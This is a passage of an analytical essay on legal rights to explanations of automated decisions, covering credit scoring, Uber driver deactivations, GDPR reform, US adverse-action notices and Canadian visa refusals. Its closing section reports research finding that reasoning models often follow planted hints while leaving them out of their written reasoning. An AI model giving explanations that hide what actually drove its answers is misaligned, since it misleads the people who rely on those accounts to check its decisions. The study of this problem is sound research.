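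The figure of 126 is more relevant to the size of the fine than to the breach. It covers one year and one ground for deactivation, and excludes suspensions for suspected fraud. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* notes that the authority has not published a count of the drivers affected. The authority set the fine by reference to Uber's worldwide turnover, about €44.5 billion in 2025. The fine is about 46% of the maximum, which is 4% of turnover, or roughly €1.78 billion.

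The amount may well change. Uber is also contesting two earlier fines that arose from the same drivers' complaints, and PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found close to 40% of announced GDPR fines, by value, had been annulled or were under challenge. Even if the fine stands, drivers will not learn from it which of their trips the software flagged as suspicious. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped drivers seek their data, is preparing a class action, but to seek compensation rather than explanations.

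### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that would amend both Article 22 and the right of access. Some of this analysis might have been different if these changes had been law at the time.

European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, objected in *Beyond Simplification* that the proposal would change Article 22 from a prohibition with exceptions into a permission with conditions. The proposal would also loosen the exception for contracts. A bank that relies on this exception currently has to show that automation is necessary, which is difficult if its staff could have decided the application themselves. Under the Commission's wording, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. EDRi expects that automation could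 then become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

The change has some merit. A lender that handles thousands of small online applications may be unable to have staff assess each one properly, and the present rule gives it a reason to add an employee who just clicks "confirm". If it could automate openly, it would have less need for this pretence, and applicants would keep the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. But the duty to give information about the logic would still apply only to solely automated decisions, so a lender that wanted to avoid that duty would still have a reason to keep the employee.

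In March 2026, a first compromise text from the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, left out the amendment to Article 22, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) welcomed its removal. The Council's explanatory note of 17 April, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), records that a second compromise had reinstated the amendment in a milder form. This version kept the prohibition on solely automated decisions, the limited exceptions and the person's right not to be subject to such a decision. It moved the Commission's point about contracts into a recital, which would explain that a deployer need not show that *only* an automated system could have made the decision.

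A recital guides the interpretation of an article but cannot override it. The milder version would therefore have left courts more room than the Commission's version to ask whether automation was necessary, although a bank would certainly have cited the recital in court.

The April text was a draft, and talks continued for another six months. In June the Council of the EU took the item off its agenda after a group of countries led by Germany asked for more time, the trade association AAVIT reported in *Digital Omnibus* (2026). Ambassadors examined a further compromise on 7 October but did not adopt it. On 21 October they agreed a negotiating position, which the Council announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

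None of this is law yet. The Council and the European Parliament can begin negotiations only once Parliament has a position, which Rudl expects in February 2027. Rijo (2026) reported in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that members of Parliament had tabled more than 1,000 amendments by late October. The final wording of Article 22 could still differ from both the Commission's and the Council's versions.

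The changes to the right of access have attracted less attention, but they could matter more to someone who suspects an error. The Commission's proposal would let organisations refuse a request for data, or charge for it, in more situations than now. According to EDRi, these include claims that the request is abusive or that it does not exclusively concern data protection. The second ground could affect a refused loan applicant, who usually wants her file because she wants the loan. Uber similarly argued that the drivers in Amsterdam were misusing the right of access to gather evidence for other disputes. The District Court rejected this argument in 2021, but a looser rule on refusals could revive it.

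The Council's April draft would have required an organisation that refused a person's request to tell her why, and left it with the burden of proving that the refusal was justified. The October position would also make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus* that the Council's press release does not make clear how much easier.

### The United Kingdom's new rule

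Britain has already relaxed its version of the prohibition. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. A deployer may now make significant decisions by solely automated means, even if they fall outside the old exceptions, provided it puts safeguards in place. Rijo explains that tighter limits remain for sensitive data.

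The UK safeguards resemble those in the EU. An organisation must give a person information about the decisions it makes about her, and enable her to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The Act does not specify that this information must include the facts that counted against her. A British bank can automate loan refusals more freely than a German one, but must still give applicants a way to challenge them.

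The human reviewer's role also matters more under the new law. It defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and requires anyone assessing that involvement to consider how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement. This power could make the rule more predictable, or it could let a minister decide that fairly limited review is enough.

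### Meaningful human involvement

The EU authorities' 2017 guidelines require more than a token review. The reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Dutch authority published a similar draft for consultation in March 2025. According to PPC Land, the draft requires reviewers to have real authority to overrule the system and to exercise that authority when the case calls for it.

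In the loan example, suppose an employee sees only the figure 0.66, the threshold of 0.70 and a button marked "refuse". She cannot find out that two of the late payments belong to somebody else, and she probably would not be allowed to lend even if she knew. Her involvement would not take the decision outside Article 22. The involvement of a loan officer who opens the file, can phone the applicant and is allowed to lend below the threshold could do so, even if she agrees with the model most of the time.

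Agreement alone therefore proves little, because a reviewer who confirms 98 out of 100 refusals may have studied each one and found the model right, or may not have looked at them. It helps to know how long she spent on each case, what information she could see and what happened when she disagreed with the model. There is experimental evidence on the separate question of whether reviewers with enough time and authority correct a model's mistakes.

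When a deployer arranges a proper review, a person makes the decision, so the rules tied to Article 22 no longer require the deployer to give the applicant information about the logic. This is odd, because the person may be unable or unwilling to explain the decision. The Dutch childcare benefits officials made their own decisions and still withheld their reasons. A loan officer who relied partly on the score may be unable to explain that part of her decision. SCHUFA would help the applicant if the officer drew strongly on a credit bureau's score, but not if she treated it as one consideration among several.

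The GDPR's rules on proof favour the decision subject, because a controller must comply with the regulation's principles and be able to demonstrate that it does. The 2017 guidelines add that a controller assessing a system's risks should record the degree of human involvement and the stage at which it occurs. If Uber says that trained staff reviewed a driver's case, it should have documents showing who they were and what they did.

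In practice, nobody asks for those documents until the driver reaches a court or regulator. She can say that her account closed without warning and that nobody spoke to her, but she knows nothing about the office in Kraków. In 2021 that evidence was not enough to defeat Uber's description of its own procedure. Two years later the Court of Appeal held the gaps in that description against Uber, which seems closer to the GDPR's rule on proof. A regulator can also inspect a company's systems, as the Dutch authority did, but the fine came six years after the French drivers' organisation first complained in 2020.

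Many people never complain. In research that the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents of the Netherlands did not know they could ask for human intervention when an automated system makes a decision about them.

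## What European courts require an explanation to contain

Under Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, an organisation that makes solely automated decisions about people must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", even if they don't ask for it. Article 15(1)(h) also lets them request this information.

None of these articles defines the phrase. A bank gives some information about its logic if it writes "our model estimates repayment from the histories of many past customers", and quite different information if it writes "your file records three late payments, which gave 0.66". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR requires anything like the second statement.

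### The right-to-explanation dispute

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017) that the GDPR requires only a general explanation. They thought it gave people a right to information about how a system works, including its criteria and expected effects, but not to the reasons for a particular decision about them.

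Wachter and colleagues based part of their case on timing. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation obtains a person's data, usually before it has made any decision about them, so the information it must give can only concern the system. Article 15 uses the same words, and they thought the meaning should be the same too. Recital 71 includes a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision", but recitals are not binding, and lawmakers left this right out of the safeguards in Article 22.

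Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disagreed in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They argued that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, at least to exercise her rights under the GDPR, such as the right to contest the decision. They also doubted that anyone could describe a system completely without explaining its decisions. A model normally gives the same output for the same inputs, so in the loan example anyone with the whole model p̂ and the recorded facts x̃ could calculate the 0.66.

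The point about complete descriptions is correct but doesn't help the applicant much, since banks do not send out their models and few applicants could run one. The argument from the right to contest is stronger. It also weakens the argument about timing, because a person can make an Article 15 request after the decision, when the deployer does have reasons to report.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

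The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) settled much of this dispute on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, identified as CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. The credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her creditworthiness automatically, and the operator told her it was too low.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to give her meaningful information about the logic behind her score. The bureau went to court, arguing that it had already told her enough and that anything more was a trade secret. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had received "equal weighting" in the calculation. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found this insufficient, because CK could not understand from it how the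 bureau had arrived at her score.

The bureau sent CK nothing more. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling, but the city refused, saying that the bureau had complied.

The score itself also did not fit the operator's refusal, because it showed that CK had very good credit standing. If the operator had relied on a different score, the bureau had explained the wrong calculation. The Vienna Administrative Court, which heard CK's challenge to the city's decision, saw clear signs that the bureau's information did not match the facts.

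That court appointed an expert to work out what the bureau should disclose. The expert's minimum list had four items:

- the personal data that the bureau had used;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value the bureau had assigned to CK for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value, such as a range of ages that all counted equally.

CK would also need a way to check whether these answers were true, so the expert wanted the bureau to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required all this.

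### The "procedure and principles actually applied"

The CJEU began with the word "meaningful", whose equivalents differ between the official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to useful information and the Romanian version to relevant information, while the English and German words can mean both intelligible and of some value. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so a deployer has to satisfy all of them.

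The Court then reasoned that the information is meant to help a person contest an automated decision, a right she cannot fully use if she doesn't understand the reasons for it. It concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives her "a genuine right to an explanation" both of how the mechanism worked and of its result. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), who advised the Court, had taken the same view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

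Selbst and Powles were right on this central question. A deployer must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach a specific result. A description of how the model usually works does not meet this requirement, and neither does an accurate description of a different calculation.

The Court did not adopt the expert's list, however. It held that a deployer cannot meet its duty by sending a complex formula or by describing every step in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The deployer must explain even a complicated system, and the person must be able to understand which of her data the system used. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must also be able to understand how the system used them.

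For scores like CK's, the Court said the Vienna court "could" find it sufficient for the bureau to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and the case-level reason in the loan example contains one. The Court did not require this kind of explanation, or say which of the many possible changes a deployer should describe.

The court said that CK could demand the profile the bureau had made for the phone operator if the bureau had never sent it to her, because a score about her is her personal data. The bureau also had to explain why that profile differed from the favourable score it had shown her. This should help other people whose explanation doesn't fit the outcome, since they can ask the deployer to account for the mismatch.

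The Court gave CK less help with checking whether an explanation was true. She can verify the recorded facts about herself, because Article 15 separately entitles her to a copy of them, but she can't verify the "principles actually applied" in the same way. The expert's list of scores would have given her a rough test, but the Court did not order it. If she suspects that the bureau has again described the wrong calculation, she has to go back to the authority or a court. She had already spent more than five years trying to enforce a judgment in her favour, over a contract worth €120 a year.

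### Trade secrets

Credit bureaus have often answered requests like CK's by claiming trade secrecy, and for a long time German law supported them. In 2014 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, applied a statute that predated the GDPR and held that a bureau's formula, the weights of its elements and its comparison groups were all secret. According to Blasek (2025), the ruling put this protection above people's interest in transparency. Austria's data protection act also generally denied access to information that would reveal a business secret.

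The CJEU held that a country cannot exclude access as a general rule to protect trade secrets, because the interests have to be weighed in each case. A bureau that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the bureau's interest against the person's and decides how much she may see. It may release only part of the information, but it should not withhold everything.

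The bureau can therefore no longer refuse to explain simply by claiming that the information is secret. It has to show the information to a judge or regulator, who may find that it isn't secret. The person is still at a disadvantage, since she can't comment on anything the judge withholds.

Secrecy is also a fairly poor reason for refusing to explain a single case. If a bank tells one applicant that three late payments gave her a score of 0.66 and one would have given 0.74, a competitor learns almost nothing about its model. The concern is more serious if someone collects such figures from thousands of applicants, because together they might be enough to approximate the formula. That would justify limiting how many figures each applicant gets, but not withholding the ones that decided her case.

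Soon after the ruling, on 11 March 2025, the Austrian data protection authority sent a circular about it to the trade association that represents credit bureaus, addressing the special right to information in credit scoring (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025).

A regional court in Bavaria took up the suggestion about different data the next month. *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (LG Bayreuth, 2025) concerned a woman whom several banks had refused consumer loans, mostly of about €2,500 to €3,000. The court ordered SCHUFA to list the data behind each score it had sent to those banks and to state what the score would have been without each item. If several similar items made no difference individually, SCHUFA had to group them and state the score without the group. The court also awarded the woman €3,000 in damages.

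The order comes from a single court of first instance, but it is far more specific than anything in the CJEU's judgment. SCHUFA could comply only by rerunning the woman's own case.

### The German judgments of October 2026

The Federal Court of Justice returned to the subject on 21 October 2026, in four cases against SCHUFA (I ZR 227/25 to I ZR 230/25). Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that the facts differ but the legal reasoning is almost identical in all four.

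*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one of them. In October 2023 SCHUFA sent a man a table of every score about him that it had passed to its customers in the previous twelve months. For each score, it gave the estimated probability that he would pay and rated the risk for several types of data, such as past payment problems, credit activity and the length of his credit history. The estimates it had given the same bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%, and SCHUFA did not explain why they differed.

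This table was entirely about him rather than a general explanation, but he still couldn't dispute it. A poor rating for credit activity might reflect two loan applications or ten, and some of them might not have been his. He also couldn't tell how much that rating mattered compared with the others.

A court in Chemnitz rejected his request for more information. The Higher Regional Court in Dresden then ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weighting of the criteria that most influenced his score and to explain how informative the score was. It did not require SCHUFA to reveal the algorithm.

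SCHUFA appealed, and the Federal Court set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that went against the company and returned all four cases for a new hearing. It found the Dresden order too vague to enforce where it referred to the criteria that influence a score "most strongly" and to the "informative value" of a score. The claimants can now reword their requests. The Federal Court also held that the Dresden court was wrong to consider it irrelevant whether a score had actually harmed the person.

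The Federal Court's reasoning was much less favourable to SCHUFA than the result. The court held that letters like the one from 2023 are not enough when a score actually decides whether a company will deal with someone. In such cases, SCHUFA must explain the criteria it uses to rate each type of data and how it weighs the types against each other. It must also address obvious puzzles, such as widely differing scores for the same person. As the CJEU had already held, it does not have to send a complex formula or describe every step.

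SCHUFA had argued that such explanations would reveal a trade secret. The Federal Court rejected this as a blanket objection and added that even a real trade secret is not absolutely protected. This is a considerable change from 2014, when the same court treated the weights as secret.

The Federal Court held that the GDPR does not entitle the claimants to an account of how scientifically sound the scoring model is. SCHUFA therefore has to explain how it rated a person's payment history, but not how often its model is right about people in general.

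### Proving that the score mattered

The duty to explain a score still applies only if the person shows that a company relied heavily on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with her. The CJEU's 2023 ruling had left her with no obvious way to get evidence of this.

According to Pfitzer, the Federal Court reasoned that the right could become worthless if she had to prove what happened inside the bank. She only has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company, and that the company or an affiliate made an unfavourable decision at around that time. A court will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on this. Six higher regional courts had previously required more proof than this.

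The Federal Court did not accept that German banks' legal duty to assess creditworthiness themselves rebutted the presumption, because that duty does not show how much weight banks give SCHUFA's score in practice. The Amsterdam judges had similarly found that the existence of reviewers at Uber did not prove that those reviewers made the decisions.

In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, Hubrig (2026) welcomes the presumption, which she calls the lightning-and-thunder rule. If a refusal quickly follows a score, courts will assume that the score caused it. But she objects strongly to the requirement of harm. Someone who just wants to know how SCHUFA rates her gets no detailed explanation until she has lost a loan or a flat. Hubrig argues that this turns a right to control one's own data into a means of limiting damage afterwards.

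Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026) reached the same conclusion about harm a few months earlier. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019. A lower court had found that a poor score could lead to automatic refusal of payment by invoice or instalments, and had considered that enough. The higher court overturned the ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had made such a decision about this man.

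These rulings follow from the text, since Article 15(1)(h) refers to the decisions that Article 22 covers, and those must significantly affect the person. Hubrig's objection is therefore to the law, but it is reasonable. A woman with two wrong entries on her file would be better off learning their effect before she applies for a mortgage than after the bank refuses it. The copy of her data might show her the entries in time, but not how much they matter.

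The requirement also makes it unclear whether SCHUFA must explain the *base score*, a general figure it calculates for each person. In the case Pfitzer describes, the man's base score was 20.22%. SCHUFA says it calculates base scores only for people's own information and doesn't send them to companies. The Dresden court must now determine whether this is true. If it is, no company can have relied on the man's base score, and SCHUFA does not have to explain it.

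The Bayreuth court described SCHUFA as adjusting the base score up or down to suit the enquiring company's industry. If SCHUFA calculated its industry scores that way, it could hardly explain one of them properly without explaining the base score too. Otherwise the man could be entitled to an explanation of the industry scores, which he had never seen before the letter, but not of the base score, which SCHUFA calculated for him to read.

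### The loan example under these rulings

Suppose the bank in the loan example refused the applicant without any human involvement, so it owes her an explanation. Neither the model description nor the score statement would be enough under the CJEU's ruling or the German judgments, because she could not tell from either which of her data the bank had used.

"Late payments weighed most" is a closer case. It does name a type of data and says something about its weight. But it leaves out the other data the bank used, and the German judgments would require the bank to explain how it had rated her payment history as well. A bank could satisfy them with a paragraph like this:

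> We rate payment history as poor if a file records three or more late payments in two years, and as fair if it records one or two. Payment history counts for about as much as income and existing debts together. We rated yours as poor.

She paid late once, so her rating should have been "fair", and she now has a reason to order a copy of her file, which would show three late payments. To discover this, she has to combine two different rights, because the bank's rule is only in the paragraph and the number of recorded late payments is only in her file.

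She still would not know whether a "fair" rating would have been enough for a loan. Only the figure of 0.74 shows that, and neither court clearly requires the bank to calculate it. The bank could follow the CJEU's suggestion about different data by telling her that "one late payment would have given 0.74", or by telling her, truthfully, that she would have got the loan with a higher income. If it told her only about income, it would have a fairly good argument that it had complied.

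Even the Bayreuth order might not produce the figure. Suppose that the bank's model lowers the estimate by the same amount for each late payment, that two late payments would give 0.70, and that the bank lends only above 0.70. If the bank had to state the result without each item, it would remove one late payment at a time, leaving two on file, and get 0.70 each time. The applicant could conclude that none of the late payments had made the difference, although the two false ones together had. The order to group similar items would not help, because it applies only when each item has no effect by itself, and here each late payment lowers the estimate.

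The bank could avoid this by rerunning her application once she has corrected the record, as Huang and Grote suggest. Her right to contest the decision might lead to that, depending on who handles her complaint. The right to an explanation, as these courts have interpreted it, gives her most of a case-level reason but doesn't guarantee all of it.

### What people receive when they ask

Before the CJEU's ruling, Jacob Dexe and colleagues tested the right for *Explaining Automated Decision-Making* (2022) by recruiting insurance customers to ask 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden how they set premiums. The replies had various gaps. The researchers suggested that differences between the GDPR's language versions could have led to different readings of the duty, a problem the CJEU later tried to resolve.

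In such studies, and in the access requests that Custers and Heijne used for their 2022 study of Article 15(1)(h), an outsider who receives a reply with little detail can't easily tell whether the company broke the rules or owed no explanation because it made no solely automated decision. The studies are also too old to show whether companies have changed their replies since 2025.

Regulators can check whether a company's explanation is adequate. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company €492,000 after it automatically rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing and did not give them adequate information when they asked for the reasons. Like CK, they were told nothing that would explain why they had been rejected despite a good record.

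In spring 2026 SCHUFA began to replace its old scores with a new one, based on twelve criteria, which it presents as more transparent. Germany's federation of consumer organisations, vzbv, reviewed complaints that people brought to advice centres between March and May. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (vzbv, 2026) reports that some people who asked why their score had fallen got no reply, or only general remarks about the method. One man who asked SCHUFA specific questions said he got "only a general explanation". When another asked SCHUFA to review his score, it replied that the score was correct and could not be changed.

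The advice centres chose these cases because they were striking, so the cases don't show how common such replies are. The complaints do suggest that publishing the criteria helped people dispute them, though people still couldn't check how SCHUFA had applied the criteria to them. Some objected that SCHUFA marked them down for moving house or switching banks to save on fees, and one asked what his flat had to do with his finances.

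A clearer legal duty may not help many of them. Most of the complaints vzbv describes are about a fall in the score itself, not a particular refusal. Under the October judgments, SCHUFA would not have to explain its ratings and weights to these people until a company had turned them down.

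## How refusal letters are written: reason codes, standard paragraphs and language models

Few refused applicants go to court, and most learn about the decision only from a letter. Someone has to put a score or an officer's impression into words for that letter. Lenders and immigration departments have mostly had an employee or a program choose a few reasons from a list, or a paragraph from a set of standard ones. Language models can now write a new paragraph for each applicant at almost no cost, though it may have little to do with how the decision was made.

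### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons since Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) in 1976. The Act and Regulation B, which implements it, cover refusals of credit, closed accounts, worse terms and refusals to raise a credit limit. A lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. It can include its reasons or tell the applicant how to get them.

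The reasons must be specific as well as being the principal ones. Regulation B rules out two answers that would fit many applicants: that the lender refused because of its internal standards, and that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score. In the loan example, the bank could not comply by sending only the statement about the score.

This duty applies whether a person or a computer made the decision, unlike the GDPR's duty to explain the logic of a decision. According to the CFPB's official interpretation, if a loan officer used judgement to refuse the applicant, the reasons must come from the parts of the record the officer reviewed. If the applicant was refused because of a credit score, the reasons must come from the factors in the score. If the score fell in a grey band between approval and refusal, and an officer then refused the applicant, the reasons must come from both. A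 lender therefore can't avoid the duty by having an employee confirm the computer's decisions.

A 1976 Senate report shows that Congress expected the notices to discourage discrimination, teach people about credit, and let applicants correct mistakes when a lender had acted on wrong information. Allowing lenders to write "length of residence" without saying what was wrong with it serves the last purpose poorly, because the applicant isn't told how long the lender thinks she has lived at her address.

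If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to tell the applicant the score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent enquiries about her credit. These factors explain the score, whereas the ECOA reasons explain the lender's decision, and the CFPB does not accept the score factors in place of the ECOA reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also applies to employers, landlords and insurers that use consumer reports, while ECOA applies only to creditors.

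### How a lender picks reasons from a score

A scorecard gives points for each of several factors and adds them up. Every factor on which a refused applicant got less than the maximum lowered her total, so the lender has to decide which ones count as the principal reasons. The CFPB's interpretation describes two acceptable methods. Both pick the factors where her points fell furthest below the average for that factor. One uses the average for applicants who only just passed, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

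Suppose that a lender requires 160 points, an applicant gets 140, and the lender states two reasons.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Her shortfall | Average of all applicants | Her shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 50 | **10** | 58 | **18** |
| Income | 50 | 52 | 2 | 65 | 15 |
| Existing debts | 35 | 38 | 3 | 55 | **20** |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 23 | **8** | 25 | 10 |
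| Total | 140 | 163 | 23 | 203 | 63 |

If the lender compares her with applicants who narrowly passed, her letter will list payment history and length of credit history as the reasons. If it compares her with all applicants, the letter will list existing debts and payment history. Her score and the scorecard are the same in both cases, and either letter would comply with Regulation B.

Neither letter is wrong. She needs 20 more points, and on the scorecard a point for lower debts counts the same as a point for a longer credit history. The factor that caused the refusal depends on whom she is compared with. The people who just passed seem the better comparison if she wants to know what separated her from approval, since the other average includes applicants who had far more points than they needed. But she can't tell from the letter which average the lender used, and an applicant who reads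 "existing debts" will probably pay off debts that are almost as low as those of people who got the loan.

Both methods also treat the file as correct, so somebody else's late payment recorded in it would add to her shortfall for payment history.

In its interpretation, the CFPB advises that giving an applicant more than four reasons is unlikely to help them. This is sensible for a scorecard with ten factors, but if a model combines several hundred inputs, the four most influential may account for only a small part of a refusal.

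### The bureau's guidance on AI and its withdrawal

Some lenders had begun to use models whose individual results they could not readily explain. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told enforcement agencies that these lenders must still give specific reasons for their decisions. A lender may not use a model for a decision if the model is too complex for the lender to identify those reasons. The bureau added in a note that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, so a lender relying on one must be able to check that the approximation is accurate.

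The CFPB's sample forms include a checklist of common reasons, and lenders may be tempted to tick whichever comes closest. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (CFPB, 2023) explains that this breaks the law if the reason is inaccurate, and that the lender must change the form or write the real reason under "other".

The bureau gave examples of reasons that are too vague. If a model refuses an applicant because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough, even if the lender treats profession as a sign of future income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" would probably not be enough, and the lender might have to name the type of shop or goods. The bureau argued that specificity matters more in such cases because people can't guess these reasons and lenders don't have to explain how a factor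 counted.

On 12 May 2025 the bureau, under new leadership, withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other guidance documents (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). It gave three reasons in its Federal Register notice (2025): it wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, it was cutting back enforcement, and, in its view, nobody had good grounds for relying on non-binding documents. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final".

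The legal duty did not change, because the circulars had never created it. The Act, Regulation B and the official interpretation still require specific and accurate reasons. Even the warning about ticking the closest box comes from the commentary on Regulation B's sample forms. Lenders no longer have the bureau's view of how these rules apply to AI, including the examples about profession and shopping. A lender that writes "insufficient projected income" today could still lose in court, but it has less reason to expect the bureau to object.

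The bureau made large changes to Regulation B in April 2026. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) lists the three main ones, which concern discrimination claims based on unequal effects, statements that discourage applicants, and special lending programmes. None of these concerns refusal notices. The campaign group Better Markets has criticised new AI guidance for banks from another federal regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, for ignoring the risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

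### Reasons missing from the menu

State authorities can enforce these rules too. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) reports that on 10 July 2025 Massachusetts announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. Most of the case was about discrimination, but part was about how Earnest's staff filled in refusal notices.

The Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance* describes how Earnest employees who refused an application by hand chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. Earnest's models used several facts about an applicant's education, such as the type of degree, the school's rank and the average loan default rate among people who went there. Various versions of the menu left out some of these facts. The attorney general alleges that when the real reason was missing, employees picked another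 one from the menu.

Earnest also used a model to generate the reasons. Sometimes it failed to produce a specific reason, and an employee with no insight into the lending model then had to work out why that model had refused the application.

Earnest denies the allegations, and no court has tested them. If they are accurate, the letters could have misled applicants without anyone intending it, because the menu omitted some reasons and employees chose from the rest. An applicant whose school had counted against her might have read that her income was too low. A false reason like this is worse than a vague one, because she would have no cause to look further and would try to fix the wrong thing.

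The settlement covers record-keeping as well as wording. Earnest must keep the inputs for each application, the model's prediction and a record of how Earnest used that prediction. It must also keep an inventory of each model's parameters and dates of use. With these records, an employee could rerun a refused application years later, which the Dutch benefits agency could not do for its risk scores.

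Even an accurate list of reasons doesn't show an applicant the recorded facts behind those reasons. Crosman (2026) explains in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that from 1 January 2027 a Colorado law will require banks to show customers the data that AI used to refuse them.

### Standard paragraphs in Canadian visa refusals

Canada's immigration department decides very large numbers of applications for visits, study and temporary work. Since 2018 many of its officers have used Chinook, a tool built on Microsoft Excel. It copies information from the department's case management system into a spreadsheet, so an officer can look through many applications without opening each one. It also offers standard wording for refusals, which the officer can select, edit and save to the applicant's file.

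The department maintains that Chinook contains no AI and neither makes nor recommends decisions. There is little evidence that it refuses people itself, as critics have often assumed. The more serious concern is that an officer can refuse an applicant with a paragraph written before she applied. "I am not satisfied that the applicant will leave Canada at the end of her stay" may be the officer's real conclusion about her, but it would fit almost anyone refused on that ground. Unless the officer adds which of her circumstances led to that conclusion, she has no specific reasoning to respond to.

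Canadian courts review such refusals for reasonableness, under the standard the Supreme Court set out in *Vavilov* (2019), and they read the officer's reasons together with the file. The reasons can be short and needn't mention every document, but the decision must make sense in light of the facts and the law. A court may set the refusal aside if the officer ignored the applicant's central argument or the main evidence against the conclusion.

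In *Patel* (2020), the Federal Court set aside the refusal of a study permit. Justice Diner accepted that visa officers work under great pressure and cannot write at length, but held that their reasons must still respond to the evidence. In *Haghshenas* (2023), the same court upheld the refusal of a work permit. The applicant had argued that Chinook made the decision, but Justice Brown found that an officer had made it. Justice Brown also found that whether AI had been used would not determine the outcome, because the court had to decide whether the result was reasonable on the record.

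This approach helps applicants because they don't have to prove how the software works. They can challenge a stock paragraph that ignores an employer's letter, whether an officer typed it or selected it. But a judge can test only whether the paragraph fits the file. If it does, the refusal will probably stand, even if the officer spent a minute on the case and chose the wording because it was at the top of the list. If the applicant wins, the court normally sends the application to a different officer, who may refuse it again with better reasons.

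Until recently, applicants often received only standard grounds for refusal and had to request the officer's notes under access-to-information law, or go to court, to learn more. On 29 July 2025 the department began attaching the notes to refusal letters for many visitor, study and work applications. This takes little effort and is useful, since applicants can now see straight away whether the officer overlooked something. It helps them much less if the notes contain the same stock paragraph as the letter.

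### Reasons written by language models

A language model can read an applicant's file and write a paragraph about them in plain language within seconds, without being limited to a fixed list of reasons. Organisations have begun to use language models to write about claims and appeals. The American insurer Allstate told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that OpenAI's models were writing nearly all the emails its representatives sent about claims, and that staff still checked them. Gizmodo reported in 2024 that Nevada's employment department had arranged that year for a Google system to draft decisions in unemployment appeals from hearing transcripts, and for a human referee to review the drafts.

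A person checks the text in both cases. She can catch a wrong date or an invented document more easily than a reason that is true of the applicant but played no part in the decision.

In the loan example, suppose the bank's scoring model refuses the applicant, and the bank gives a language model her file and the outcome and asks for a letter. It might write, "Your income is modest for the amount you asked to borrow." This would be a guess, because the language model had no information about how the scoring model reached 0.66, though it could be true and sounds more personal than anything on a checklist. The bank could avoid such guesses by supplying the recorded facts, the score and the results of rerunning her application with different values. The language model could then write that one late payment would have given a score of 0.74, and an employee could check both numbers.

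The problem is harder when the language model makes or recommends the decision. The model can generate an explanation of its answers, and several experiments in 2025 tested whether such explanations match what determined the answers.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, evidently because of the hint, the researchers checked whether the hint appeared in the reasoning the model had written before answering. On average, it appeared in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1. In the rest, the model usually argued for the answer as if there had been no hint.

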